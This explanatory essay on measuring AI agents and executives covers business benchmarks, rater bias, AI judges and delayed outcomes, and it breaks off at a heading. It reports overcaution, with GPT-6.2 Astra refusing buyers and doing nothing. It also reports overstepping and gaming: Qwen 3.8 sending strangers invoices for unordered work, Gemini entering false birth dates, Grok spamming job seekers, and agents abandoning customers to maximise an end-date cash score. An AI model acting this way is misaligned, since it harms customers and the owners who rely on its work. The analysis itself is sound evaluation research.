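YC-Bench, the simulated start-up described earlier, uses a safer scoring method. He et al. run each model on three seeds to vary the market, then average its final funds so that bankruptcies count against it. The agent starts with $200,000, chooses contracts and assigns staff to them. For about a third of the clients, the simulator increases the work after the agent accepts a contract, until the deadline is nearly impossible to meet. These contracts pay well, so the agent can identify the bad clients only from its own record of failures. The harness deletes all but the last 20 turns of its history, so an agent that doesn't write down a bad client's name may well accept that client's next offer. Bad clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies. Claude Opus 4.6 led with an average of $1.27 million, and five of the twelve models made a profit.

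Neither NovaMind nor the YC-Bench start-up faces rivals that can reason. NovaMind's simulated competitor responds to improvements in NovaMind's product, but by a formula. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the lack of reasoning rivals matters by having 15 models run football clubs for 20 simulated years. In the solo version, each model competes against scripted clubs. In the Arena, all 15 models and one scripted club share a league, so a player signed by one club is unavailable to the others.

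Claude Fable 5 came first in both versions and also leads the models on CEO-Bench, which is some evidence that its ability carries over. Below first place, the solo rankings did not hold in the Arena, where ten different models won the league title at some point. A solo score can therefore identify an outstanding model and still be a poor guide to how two ordinary ones would fare against each other. Shared competition is closer to real business, but it makes a model's score depend on its rivals, and a different set of rivals could produce a different order.

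Six people also played the solo version. Four of their clubs failed, and the best of the six finished level with the weakest models. All six were first-time players, so their results are a low standard for judging the models. A more useful test would compare experienced managers with novices in the same simulation. If the experienced managers did no better, the game would probably be measuring something other than management.

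### Fifteen real businesses

Andon Labs ran a more realistic test by letting agents trade with the public. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, three models had to invent businesses and make as much profit as possible. Each model started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments and a website. The agents could not email strangers to find customers. They had to give refunds readily, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The businesses ran for 77 hours from 30 November, and the results came out in December 2026.

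| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money. An agent that left its $5,000 untouched would have come first.

GPT-6.2 Astra came close to that strategy. Faisal reports that it spent an average of $65 per business on advertising, would not agree to websites' terms of service for any of them, and asked for human help 21 times in a test that allowed none. It also read the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away people who wanted to buy. Andon Labs said that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Astra based this conclusion more on pessimism than on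 data. Astra may have been right about its prospects over three days, but an owner who wanted a business would have learned almost nothing from its win.

Claude Fable 5.2 made nearly all the sales, mainly of funeral programmes and of energy reports that builders need for permits. Its funeral business had the highest revenue, $338 from two sales, but also the largest loss, because it spent about $840. Across its five businesses, Fable spent roughly $1,710 and took in $698. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same prices and spending, it would have taken in about $1,640 and nearly broken even. This estimate ignores the cost of filling the extra orders, but it suggests that Fable, which ranked second to an agent with no customers, was closer to running a viable business than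 its rank implies.

The ranking is also uncertain, even as a measure of how well the models preserved cash. With five businesses per model, Astra's $113 lead over Fable is only about 1.3 times the uncertainty in the difference, while its lead over Gemini 4 Neon is about three times the uncertainty. Neon probably did worse than Astra at preserving cash, but it is much less clear whether Fable did.

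The short test also penalizes anyone who invests. Advertising costs money at once, whereas repeat customers and a better website pay off later. CEO-Bench has the same problem in a version of its simulation cut to 50 days, in which no model tested finished above its starting cash. The paper concludes that models are weak at pursuing short-term goals too, but perhaps no strategy can build a software company and recover the cost in 50 days. In that case, the best plan would be to spend as little as possible. Distinguishing between these two explanations would require knowing how much a very good strategy could earn in 50 days.

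### What the bank balance omits

A score based on final cash treats the company as worth nothing beyond its bank balance. Suppose that on day 490 NovaMind could spend $100,000 on research that would bring in $150,000 by day 540. An owner should usually want the research done, but it would take $100,000 off the agent's score. The top models appear to have responded to this incentive. GPT-5.6 Sol let its customer base fall to zero by day 420, and Claude Opus 4.8 had lost all its customers long before the end. Claude Fable 5 kept about 7,000 customers into the final weeks, but on day 469 it forecast that weekly spending on operations would fall from $35,000 to $7,000 by the end.

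All of this is reasonable for an agent instructed to maximise cash on day 500. It is an extreme form of the deferred maintenance in the earlier profit example. But a buyer would pay more for a company with 7,000 subscribers than for one with the same cash and no subscribers.

Reputation has a similar problem in CEO-Bench. Unhappy customers make it harder to attract new ones, so a bad reputation eventually reduces cash, but this effect shrinks to nothing as the last day approaches. Staff matter even less in YC-Bench. The agent can see how fast each employee works and must pay their rising salaries, but it cannot hire or fire anyone and nobody ever resigns. The agent therefore cannot fail by driving away every good employee, which would be a serious failure for a manager in a real company.

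A cash score can also reward conduct that is wrong or illegal. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven agents each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They sent 2,797 emails and made no genuine revenue. Qwen 3.8 offered to audit people's code, and when email services limited its messages, it began invoicing strangers for work they had not ordered. It sent 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, before Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and voided them. If one recipient had paid by mistake, Qwen would have led the seven models on revenue. Grok 4.5 emailed job seekers so persistently that one of them complained on a public forum, but the complaint would not have affected a cash score.

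MMM-Bench dealt with part of this by banning unsolicited messages in advance. Its ranking still did not reflect that Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, or that Fable refused to do so. The ranking also left out the cost of running the models, which can be the largest expense. In the Bottleneck Labs trial, the agents used about $2,800 of computing and spent about $360 on everything else.

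### Whether to score more than cash

FM-Bench is an attempt to put some of these things back. For a club that has completed its 20 years and has nothing negative in its record, the score is:

score = 18 ln(1 + H/60) + 10 ln(1 + V/40) + 6 ln(1 + M/80)

H is points for sporting success, with 100 for each league title. V is the rise in the club's net worth after inflation, and M is the value of its players, both in millions. Because of the logarithms, each extra title or million adds less than the one before. Wang and colleagues also count only 30% of any cash beyond three years' wages, and average net worth and player values over the last three seasons, so a club gains little by selling everything at the end.

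For example, a club with 500 points, a gain of 200 million and players worth 160 million scores about 65. A club that wins nothing, gains 600 million and keeps players worth 20 million scores about 29, though it would rank higher by wealth.

This describes a successful football club better, but it does not fully solve the problem of the end date. Across the 15 models, those that cut back more on slow investments as the final season approached tended to score higher (the correlation was 0.58 in absolute value). The weights are also a matter of choice. Wang and colleagues tuned them on scripted clubs before scoring any model. Among other things, they required a program acting at random to score lowest, followed by an idle one, then a sensible one, then one with access to hidden information. This is a sensible check, but many other sets of weights would pass it and could rank the 15 models differently.

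The main argument for a simple score is that everyone can understand final cash, no judge has to interpret it, and the people running the test have few ways to adjust it in favour of the result they expected. Over 500 days, careless pricing, neglected customers and overspending all eventually affect the bank balance, so the score reflects them without anyone having to decide how much each should count. As long as more than half of the runs on CEO-Bench end in bankruptcy, what the score leaves out is not the most urgent problem, because a company that runs out of money has failed on almost any definition.

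The omissions will matter more as agents improve, because an agent that is better at raising cash will also be better at finding ways to raise it at the expense of whatever the score leaves out. Developers could keep cash as the main figure and report rule breaches separately, so that profit cannot offset a false invoice. To account for the value left in the company on the last day, the researchers could have the same rule-based program run NovaMind for another 200 days after the agent's 500, and score the cash at the end. An agent that had let all its customers leave would then score lower, because the program would start with none.

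## Bias and disagreement among human and AI raters

Someone has to judge most of what a cash score leaves out, such as whether a manager trained a successor or dealt honestly with customers, and the rating depends partly on who gives it. Companies usually ask the manager's boss, while AI developers ask professionals in the field or, more cheaply, another AI model.

A *halo effect* occurs when a rater's general impression of someone influences how they rate that person's separate qualities. A boss who likes a manager's presentations may also give high marks for budgeting, which the boss has hardly seen. *Leniency* is a tendency to give everyone high marks. Both are *idiosyncratic rater effects*, which are influences on the ratings that come from the particular rater. Researchers detect them when all of one rater's marks rise and fall together but don't follow other raters' marks.

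These effects are biases because they would recur if the same boss rated the same manager again, whereas a random error, such as ticking the wrong box, probably would not. A boss can therefore be very consistent and still disagree with everyone else.

Leniency does little harm when one boss rates all the candidates, but it can mislead a company that compares candidates rated by different bosses. Suppose one boss gives an average of 4.2 out of 5 and another gives 3.4. A manager who gets 4.0 from the first boss is below that boss's average, while a manager who gets 3.8 from the second is well above the second boss's average. The company could subtract each boss's average from the scores they give, but this would be unfair if the first boss has better staff. To tell leniency from better staff, the company needs some managers whom both bosses know well enough to rate.

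### How far supervisors agree

Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt combined many earlier studies in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996). When two supervisors rated the same employee's overall performance, their ratings had an average correlation of 0.52. If ratings follow a bell curve, two supervisors comparing the same two employees would agree on the better one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Peers agreed with one another less than supervisors did. Raters also agreed more with themselves than with other raters, as expected if much of the disagreement comes from bias.

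Newer estimates are higher. Many earlier studies compared a direct supervisor with a more senior leader, who may see less of the employee's work. *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, 2023) used only the 22 samples in which both raters supervised the employee directly, and found an average interrater reliability of 0.65. The average was 0.67 for ratings that researchers collected and 0.60 for ratings that companies collected for their own use.

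Zhou and colleagues also found an average interrater reliability of 0.65, across 132 samples, in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024). But the figure was only 0.57 for managers, compared with 0.68 for other employees, and they advise against using one average for all jobs. Agreement about chief executives could be lower still, because their boards see little of their daily work.

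*Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) investigated why raters disagree, which a correlation between two raters doesn't show. It used two data sets, covering 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers rated themselves on the same three.

Having seven raters helps separate the possible causes of high marks. If all seven give a manager high marks, the manager is probably good. If only the two bosses do, the marks probably reflect their position as bosses. If only one rater gives high marks on all three aspects, the cause is that rater.

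| Source of variation in ratings | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| The individual rater | 62% | 53% |
| The manager's performance | 21% | 25% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |

The rater's role had a small effect on ratings from bosses and subordinates and none on ratings from peers. More than half of the variation in ratings came from individual raters, so a company that promotes whoever gets the highest rating from a single boss will often promote the person with the most generous boss.

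On these figures, two raters' marks for one aspect of performance would correlate at 0.2 to 0.3, well below 0.52. This may be partly because marks for one aspect are noisier than marks for overall performance.

### Whether disagreement is error

How researchers treat this disagreement affects how good hiring tests appear to be. Suppose a test correlates at 0.30 with supervisors' ratings. Noise in the ratings lowers that correlation, so researchers often correct it by dividing by the square root of the ratings' reliability. The corrected correlation is 0.42 if the reliability is 0.52, but only 0.37 if it is 0.65. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* suggests that people underrate hiring tests partly because they forget how little of the variation in ratings comes from performance.

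In *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings* (2000), Murphy and DeShon objected that the correction treats disagreement between raters as random error, when raters differ in systematic ways. The correlation between two raters can therefore underestimate the true reliability, for instance if they have seen different parts of the job, or overestimate it if they share a prejudice. Murphy and DeShon preferred *generalizability theory*, which estimates separately how much variation comes from raters, from occasions and from the questions on the form. As Gottfredson explains, researchers can then choose which of these to count as error, depending on how they will use the ratings.

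In *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability* (2000), Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones replied that agreement between raters does indicate reliability. They accused Murphy and DeShon of confusing reliability with validity, which concerns whether the raters are measuring the right thing. They also argued that the objection, if accepted, would rule out every measurement model in psychology. Murphy and DeShon answered in *Progress in psychometrics* (2000) that their critics were defending assumptions the field had abandoned, and that a measurement model should reflect how people actually produce the scores.

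Suppose a division head has cut costs sharply and half the team has resigned. The finance director rates the division head 5 out of 5, and the head of personnel gives a 2. If the board wants to know whether another colleague would give the same rating, Schmidt and his colleagues are right to call this disagreement low reliability. But the disagreement is not evidence that the finance director has misjudged the division head's control of costs. The board would learn more from the two separate ratings than from their average of 3.5.

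Most disagreement is probably not of this useful kind. If raters disagreed mainly because they saw the manager from different positions, two bosses should agree with each other much more than either agrees with a subordinate, but Scullen and colleagues found only a small difference. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* argues that a rater's position matters more than Scullen and colleagues allowed, and Lance (2008) argues that researchers have mistaken real differences in perspective for bias because of the statistical method they borrowed. Even so, two bosses who see the same work by a manager can rate it differently because one is harder to please.

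### Adding more raters

The usual remedy is to average several raters. If one rater's reliability is r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

reliability of the average = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Averaging ratings from several people reduces the effect of differences between raters, just as averaging an executive's results over several years reduces the effect of luck. If r = 0.52, the reliability of the average rating is 1.04 ÷ 1.52, or 0.68, for two raters and 2.08 ÷ 2.56, or 0.81, for four. Reaching 0.90 would take nine raters, and a company can seldom find nine people who know a manager's work well enough to rate it.

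The formula assumes that whatever the raters share is the manager's performance. In an invented example, 30% of the variance in ratings comes from performance, 22% from a bias that every rater shares, and 48% from differences between individual raters. Two raters' scores would correlate at 0.52, because they share the first two parts. Averaging four raters' scores reduces the 48 to 12. The total variance is now 64, of which 52 is shared, so the reliability is 0.81, as the formula predicts. But only 30 of the 64, or 47%, comes from performance. As more raters are added, the reliability approaches 1, but the share from performance never exceeds 30 ÷ 52, or 58%.

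### Knowing how things turned out

Raters who all know the results are likely to share a bias. In 1975 Staw had 60 undergraduates work in groups on a financial puzzle for half an hour, then told some groups that they had done quite well and others that they had not. The feedback was made up, but students who heard that their group had succeeded described themselves, their colleagues and the group more favourably. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Performance-Cue Bias* (Moody, 2005) reports that another 60 students who only read and heard about a group's work responded in the same way.

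Staw criticized a common kind of research in which psychologists relied on group members' own descriptions of their groups. Such studies had reported, for example, that close-knit groups perform better. McElroy (1979), in *The Attribution Process and Organization Research*, explains that members who already know their group has done well may infer that it must have been close-knit.

People who have worked together for only half an hour might rely on the feedback because they know little about their group. McElroy, Chacko and Downey (1979), in *Attribution of the 'causes' of performance*, therefore repeated the experiment with both new groups and groups that had worked together for 12 weeks. The new groups produced almost the same result as Staw's, and 12 weeks of shared experience weakened the effect less than the researchers had expected.

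Moody combined 43 results of this kind, from 4,013 participants. Raters who heard good news gave ratings 0.65 standard deviations higher than raters who heard bad news, which means that a rater from the first set would rate the same group higher than a rater from the second about 68% of the time. The effect was 0.98 standard deviations for general evaluations and 0.52 for reports of specific behaviour. A board should therefore get a less biased answer by asking whether an executive consulted the finance team before a purchase than by asking whether the executive is a good listener. However, all the studies used undergraduates in laboratories, and directors who have watched an executive for years may be harder to sway.

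Outcome bias also affects judgements of single decisions. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusably wrong) to 3 (clearly right). In one case, a physician recommends a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life, but that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no, although their ratings had shown the bias.

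Raters are sometimes right to take results into account, because an executive usually knows things the board doesn't, and a bad result may suggest that the executive ignored a warning. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey told their participants everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. In another experiment, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost, although he could not have known more about the wheel than they did.

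Anyone who now judges HP's purchase of Autonomy knows about the write-down that followed, and that knowledge can bias their rating. Nine directors who knew about it might agree closely that the decision was careless, but their agreement would be weak evidence that it was. A company can avoid this bias by collecting ratings of a decision before its results arrive. If the results are already known, training raters can help. In Moody's analysis, the bias was 0.30 standard deviations among raters who had received some kind of training and 0.70 among those who had not. In one successful method, raters reported only behaviour they could recall vividly. In another, they discussed what they had seen before agreeing on a rating.

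### Blind comparisons of professional work

People who grade AI agents usually judge a finished piece of work, without a later profit figure that could mislead them. They may still be harsher or more generous because a machine produced it. To address this, GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, uses blind comparisons in which a professional chooses between an AI model's work and a human expert's work on the same task without knowing which is which. The people who wrote the tasks also wrote detailed scoring guides to help graders compare the work, according to *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026).

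Asking graders to compare two pieces of work removes the effect of leniency, because a harsh grader will be harsh on both, but it doesn't remove personal taste. A grader who likes short memos will favour the shorter one, and if most graders like elegant slides, hiring more graders won't remove that bias. Hiding who produced each piece is effective only if graders can't recognise a model's style.

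*LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) used similar comparisons to judge agents that turned design files into working web pages. One expert compared 135 pairs of results without knowing which agent had produced them. The expert showed no tendency to favour the page in a particular position, and only 4.2% of the preferences were circular (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A). The expert was therefore consistent, but the study used only one, so it can't show whether another expert would have chosen differently.

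Work can also win a comparison only because the alternative was worse. The same expert scored the winning pages out of 5, where 5 meant ready for use and 4 meant that an engineering team would still need one short cycle of work to finish the page. Only 60% of the winners scored 4 or more. An employer who hears that an agent won most of its comparisons might therefore underestimate how much repair its work needs.

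### AI judges and their preferences

An *AI judge* is a model that grades the work of another model. It is much cheaper than a professional and can grade thousands of pieces of work, but it has rater effects of its own. Asthana and colleagues relied on human experts because AI judges are known to favour longer answers, tell people what they want to hear, and prefer their own outputs. The preference for length is a particular problem in professional work, where an agent could raise its score by adding ten pages to a report that a busy executive would want to be two pages long.

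In *LH-Bench*, three AI judges read the record of each run on the web-page tasks and rated how well the agent had worked on a scale of 1 to 5. The judges and the agents came from the same three companies, so the ratings can be checked for favouritism. Claude Code ran a Claude model, Codex a GPT model and Gemini CLI a Gemini model.

| Agent | Score from Gemini judge | Score from Claude judge | Score from GPT judge |
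|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.50 | 3.37 | 2.92 |
| Codex | 3.51 | 3.11 | 2.82 |
| Gemini CLI | 3.06 | 2.70 | 2.67 |

The Gemini judge was the most lenient, with an average score about half a point above the GPT judge's. The Claude judge scored Claude Code 0.26 points above Codex, while the GPT judge put the gap at 0.10 and the Gemini judge scored the two equally. This could be favouritism, but the difference is small given that each agent's average is uncertain by more than 0.1 points. The other judges did not favour their own companies' agents. The GPT judge ranked Codex below Claude Code, and the Gemini judge ranked Gemini CLI last.

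The grounds for suspicion are stronger in a different set of tasks, in which the agents made videos and presentations for 41 courses. Human experts preferred Codex and Gemini CLI equally often, in 34.2% of each agent's comparisons. The AI judge's scores would have given Codex nearly the same rate, 33.1%, but Gemini CLI 47.8%. Gupta and Chandwani think the judge probably gave too much weight to polish and too little to accuracy. But the only AI judge for these tasks was Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that Gemini CLI was running, so it may also have favoured work like its own. AI judges from other companies could help distinguish these explanations. The same doubt applies to Claude's 76% success rate on open-ended coding tasks, because another copy of Claude judged the work.

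### What agreement between AI judges is worth

Researchers often measure agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, written κ, because judges who mostly give the same verdict will often agree by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two judges each pass 80% of all work. If they judged at random, both would pass 64% of it and both would fail 4%, so they would agree 68% of the time. If they actually agree 84% of the time, κ is their agreement above chance (0.16) divided by the most they could have had (0.32), or 0.5. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For marks from 1 to 5, Gupta and Chandwani used a version of κ that penalises disagreements by the square of their size, so a gap of two marks counts four times as much as a gap of one.

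They first had the three judges score 92 runs against eight criteria written by a language model, and κ averaged 0.46. When the judges scored the same runs against four criteria written by experienced engineers, the average rose to 0.60. They conclude that expert knowledge makes AI judges more reliable. That may well be true, but halving the number of criteria could also have made the judges' task easier. Almost all the improvement was in the Gemini judge's agreement with the other two, which rose from 0.44 to 0.65 with the Claude judge and from 0.31 to 0.52 with the GPT judge. Agreement between the Claude and GPT judges barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.64. The Gemini judge may have interpreted something in the first set of criteria differently from the other two.

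The engineers based their criteria on events a judge could find in the record, such as whether the agent had listed the design's colours and fonts in a file before building. Agreement was highest, at 0.67, on whether the agent had checked that its page worked. It was lowest, at 0.34, on how well the agent had structured the page's components, which is harder to reduce to a single event. Test designers could raise agreement further by dropping criteria like that one, but the test would cover less of the job.

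The engineers' document served as both the agents' instructions and the basis for scoring them, so an agent could lose marks for reaching a good result by a different method.

The AI judges agreed with each other much more than with the human expert. On individual runs, κ between the AI judges and the expert was only 0.08 for the finished pages and 0.06 for the way the agent had worked. If the κ of 0.60 among the AI judges is treated as a correlation, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of the three judges a reliability of about 0.82. Their average would then be more repeatable than that of four typical supervisors, but it would barely help predict what this expert would think of a particular run.

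Some of this disagreement has causes other than poor judging. The expert looked at finished pages, whereas the three judges scored the process that produced them. The expert may also have had unusual tastes. And if most of the expert's marks went to pages that had won a comparison, there were few bad pages for the expert and the judges to agree on. The AI judges did better at comparing agents over many runs, since they and the expert both ranked Gemini CLI last on the web-page tasks. Their scores could therefore help a developer choose between agents, but would be of little use to a manager deciding whether to accept one piece of work.

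### Passing automatic checks and doing the job

Automatic checks need no raters, but work can pass them and still be unsatisfactory. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents' performance "drops substantially" when graders judge the work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring. METR measures time horizons mainly on automatically scored tasks, which it gives as one reason why an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate every job.

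On the web-page tasks in *LH-Bench*, for example, Gemini CLI produced a page that could go online in all 30 of its runs, while Codex did so in 21 of 34. A test that checked only for this would have ranked Gemini CLI far ahead, but the human expert preferred Codex's pages in 57% of comparisons and Gemini CLI's in 31%. Both results are useful to someone choosing an agent.

Asthana and colleagues gave 70 management consulting tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's o3-deep-research and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro deep-research. Each report went through about 15 automatic checks, and a former consultant then scored it from 0 to 3 on five criteria, including accuracy, reasoning and presentation. To be acceptable, a report had to pass at least 80% of the checks, average at least 2.5 on the criteria and have no zeros. OpenAI's agent met this standard on 15.7% of tasks, and the other two each met it on 12.9%.

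The rule against zeros stops good presentation from making up for a serious error. A report might pass 90% of the checks and score 3 on four criteria, but score 0 for accuracy because it invented a source. If the checks and the consultant's scores counted equally, it would get 85 out of 100. Under the rule against zeros, it gets nothing. A client might prefer this rule for a task like the one in which a single wrong revenue figure would lead a packaging company to commit about €4.5 billion to investments on a false basis.

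A second expert reviewed every set of scores and could confirm, correct or reject them. This should catch mistakes, but the reviewer was checking a colleague's scores rather than grading the report afresh. The Spearman–Brown formula would overstate the benefit of this second opinion because it assumes independent ratings. A report that averaged 2.6 with one consultant might have averaged 2.4 with another and failed. Measuring how often that happens would require the second consultant to score the reports separately.

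## Decisions whose results arrive late

A former consultant can grade an agent's report in an afternoon, but a client who follows the report's advice may wait years to find out whether it was good. Many of an executive's most important decisions involve a similar wait. Suppose a chief executive spends $60 million a year for five years on a new factory, then leaves. The factory opens in the sixth year and adds $90 million a year to profit. The accounts show five weak years under the executive who decided to build the factory, then a recovery under a successor who had no part in that decision.

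### How delay weakens the evidence

The board had to decide whether to renew the executive's contract long before it could judge the factory. At the end of the fourth year, it knew only that the company had spent $240 million and earned nothing back, which would also be true of a bad investment. Boards probably face this problem often, since the average chief executive appears in Quigley and Hambrick's data for less than six years. Waiting for the evidence isn't much of a solution, because a company that took eight years to decide on a promotion would probably lose the candidate to a faster employer.

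Events during the wait also affect the result. Suppose differences in the quality of decisions about factories produce a standard deviation of $20 million in annual profit. Each year between approval and opening, changes in energy prices, competition and other conditions independently shift a factory's future annual profit by a standard deviation of $10 million. If factories opened after one year, the decision would account for 80% of the variance in profit (400 ÷ (400 + 100)). If they opened after eight years, it would account for a third (400 ÷ (400 + 800)). Averaging over more decisions reduces the effect of luck, which grows with the delay.

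Delay also makes it hard for executives to learn from their decisions. Kahneman and Klein argued in 2009 that people develop trustworthy intuitions only when their surroundings are fairly regular and they get prompt, clear feedback. Kahneman has contrasted anaesthetists, who usually see the effects of their actions quickly, with radiologists, who seldom find out whether a diagnosis was right. An executive who approves a large investment every two years and waits eight years for each result will approve three more before learning how the first turned out, and will see only about a dozen results in thirty years. By the time a result arrives, the executive may have forgotten the original reasoning, or may remember it in a way that fits the outcome. An executive who changes companies may never see the results.

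### Rankings that change over time

Even a prompt and accurate measurement can mislead a board if the current best performers do not stay the best. Industrial psychologists call this problem *dynamic criteria*. In a 1960 study, Ghiselli and Haire followed newly hired taxi drivers through their first 18 weeks and found that early takings poorly predicted later ones.

Barrett, Caldwell and Alexander argued in 1985 that there was little good evidence for dynamic criteria, and that unreliable measurement could explain much of the apparent change in workers' rankings. The objection is reasonable, since two noisy measurements will rank people differently even if nobody has changed. But if noise were the only cause, workers' output in the first week would correlate about as well with their output in the twentieth week as in the second. Deadrick and Madigan found in 1990 that correlations between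 sewing-machine operators' results fell as the gap between measurements grew, which suggests that some operators' performance really did change relative to that of others.

A modest change each year can add up to a large one. Suppose managers' performance in one year correlates at 0.8 with their performance in the next, and each further year multiplies the correlation by 0.8. After five years the correlation is 0.33. If performance follows a bell curve, the better of two managers this year will still be the better one next year about 80% of the time, but only about 61% of the time five years from now.

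In 1989, Murphy suggested a reason for such changes. When a job is new or changing, people have to learn quickly and solve unfamiliar problems, so general mental ability matters a lot. Once the work is familiar, motivation and personality may matter more. A board that judges a chief executive on a turbulent first year could choose someone who is less suited to the calmer years that follow, when the results of the early decisions arrive.

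An AI model doesn't gain experience in quite this way, because its developer usually freezes its parameters before release. An agent that starts out worse than another can still overtake it during a long project, for instance by keeping better notes.

### The surrogate index

The usual remedy for delay is a *surrogate outcome*, an early measurement used in place of a later result. Cancer researchers may measure tumour size when they want to know whether a treatment prevents deaths. For a company's decisions, the share price is an obvious candidate, because it reflects what investors expect the company to earn. HP's shares fell by about a fifth the day after it announced that it would buy Autonomy. But HP had also cut its profit forecast and said that it might leave the personal computer business, so the fall did not reflect investors' view of the purchase alone.

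One early measurement will often miss part of the eventual result. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several into a prediction of the later outcome. Suppose researchers want to know whether a job-training programme raises employment nine years later. They could proceed as follows, with invented numbers and only one early measurement for simplicity:

1. The researchers find older records of people whose employment they can trace for nine years. In these records, each extra quarter of work during the first six quarters goes with an employment rate 5 percentage points higher nine years later.
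2. They assign new applicants at random to training or to no training, and record their employment for six quarters. They then use the older records to predict each applicant's employment rate in nine years. This prediction is the *surrogate index*.
3. They subtract the average index of the untrained group from that of the trained group. If training raises early employment from 3.0 quarters to 3.6, the estimated long-term effect is 0.6 × 5, or 3 percentage points.

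In general, if S stands for the early measurements and Y for the final result:

surrogate index = expected value of Y, given S

estimated effect = average index with treatment − average index without treatment

Athey and colleagues tried the method in 2019 on a job-training experiment in California. They found that employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. The standard errors were also 35% smaller than those from the actual nine-year results. Matching that precision with the actual results would take about 2.4 times as many people (1 ÷ 0.65²). The index can be more precise because it leaves out much of the luck that affects people's careers after the sixth quarter.

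This works only if, among people with the same early measurements, the final result does not depend on whether they received the treatment. If the California programme had also given people a qualification that helped them only in the fifth year, the index would have missed that benefit. The relationship between the early measurements and the final result in the older records must also hold for the new applicants.

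In one example from medicine, doctors once gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because survivors with many irregular beats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs. In its first results, which appeared in 1989, 7.7% of the patients taking them had died, compared with 3.0% of those taking a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but they also affected the heart in other ways that were sometimes fatal.

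Executives can break the assumption on purpose. Suppose that, across many companies, each extra $10 million of orders in an executive's first year has been followed by an extra $2 million of annual profit five years later. A board judges its new chief executive on orders, and the executive raises them by $50 million. The index therefore predicts an extra $10 million of annual profit five years later. But $40 million of the orders came from customers who would have bought later anyway but accepted steep discounts to buy early. Only $10 million is new business, worth $2 million a year in profit. If customers now expect discounts that cost the company $6 million a year, annual profit ends up $4 million lower than it would have been.

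The board could catch this trick by adding the size of discounts to its index, but the executive might then loosen credit checks or promise features that the company can't deliver. Managers who shift reported profits from one year to another exploit a similar weakness. Measurements that predicted well when nobody was trying to raise them are therefore weaker evidence once someone's bonus depends on them.

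Even without gaming, the method estimates an average effect across a group. A retailer with 400 branch managers could use it to compare two ways of training them. A board with one chief executive could use the same research to choose which early signs to watch, but would still have little idea whether that executive's factory will pay off.

### Three-year results and two-month models

AI developers release new models much more often than companies replace their chief executives. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) lists four versions of Claude Opus released between 16 April and 22 September 2026, an average of 53 days apart. At that pace, a company that let one of them make a decision with a three-year result would see about twenty newer versions before it found out whether the decision was right. The company would still learn something about the old model from the result, but it would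 probably have stopped using that model long before.

Unlike a board, a developer can keep the old model and give the new one the same decision. If the new model makes the same choice for the same reasons, the old result is evidence about both models. If it chooses differently, nobody knows how its choice would have turned out. The developer could instead test the new model on past decisions whose results are known, but the model may have learned those results in training. A simulation such as *CEO-Bench* avoids the wait, though the usefulness of its results depends on whether its rules resemble a real market.

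Delay affects how developers train models as well as how they test them. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the behaviour behind the high-scoring attempts more likely. A program can check a hundred attempts at a coding problem in minutes. A company can't build a hundred factories to get a hundred scores for its choice of factory, and it would have to wait years for the result of the one it did build. That single score would also do little to show which of the thousands of steps had been mistakes.

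We would therefore expect AI to improve fastest at work that a program can check, and there is some evidence that it has. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. It found no similar acceleration on another test that gave models no external tools, although there was too little early data to be confident. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) similarly reports that, where progress is easy to verify, agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but that they are significantly weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an adversary.

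Developers can train models on work whose results arrive late by rewarding a substitute for those results, such as an AI judge's score for a business plan. Training then reinforces whatever raises the score, even if it doesn't improve the plan. The model is in much the same position as the executive whose bonus depends on orders, but it may get many thousands of attempts to find what the judge overlooks.

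### METR's judgement tasks

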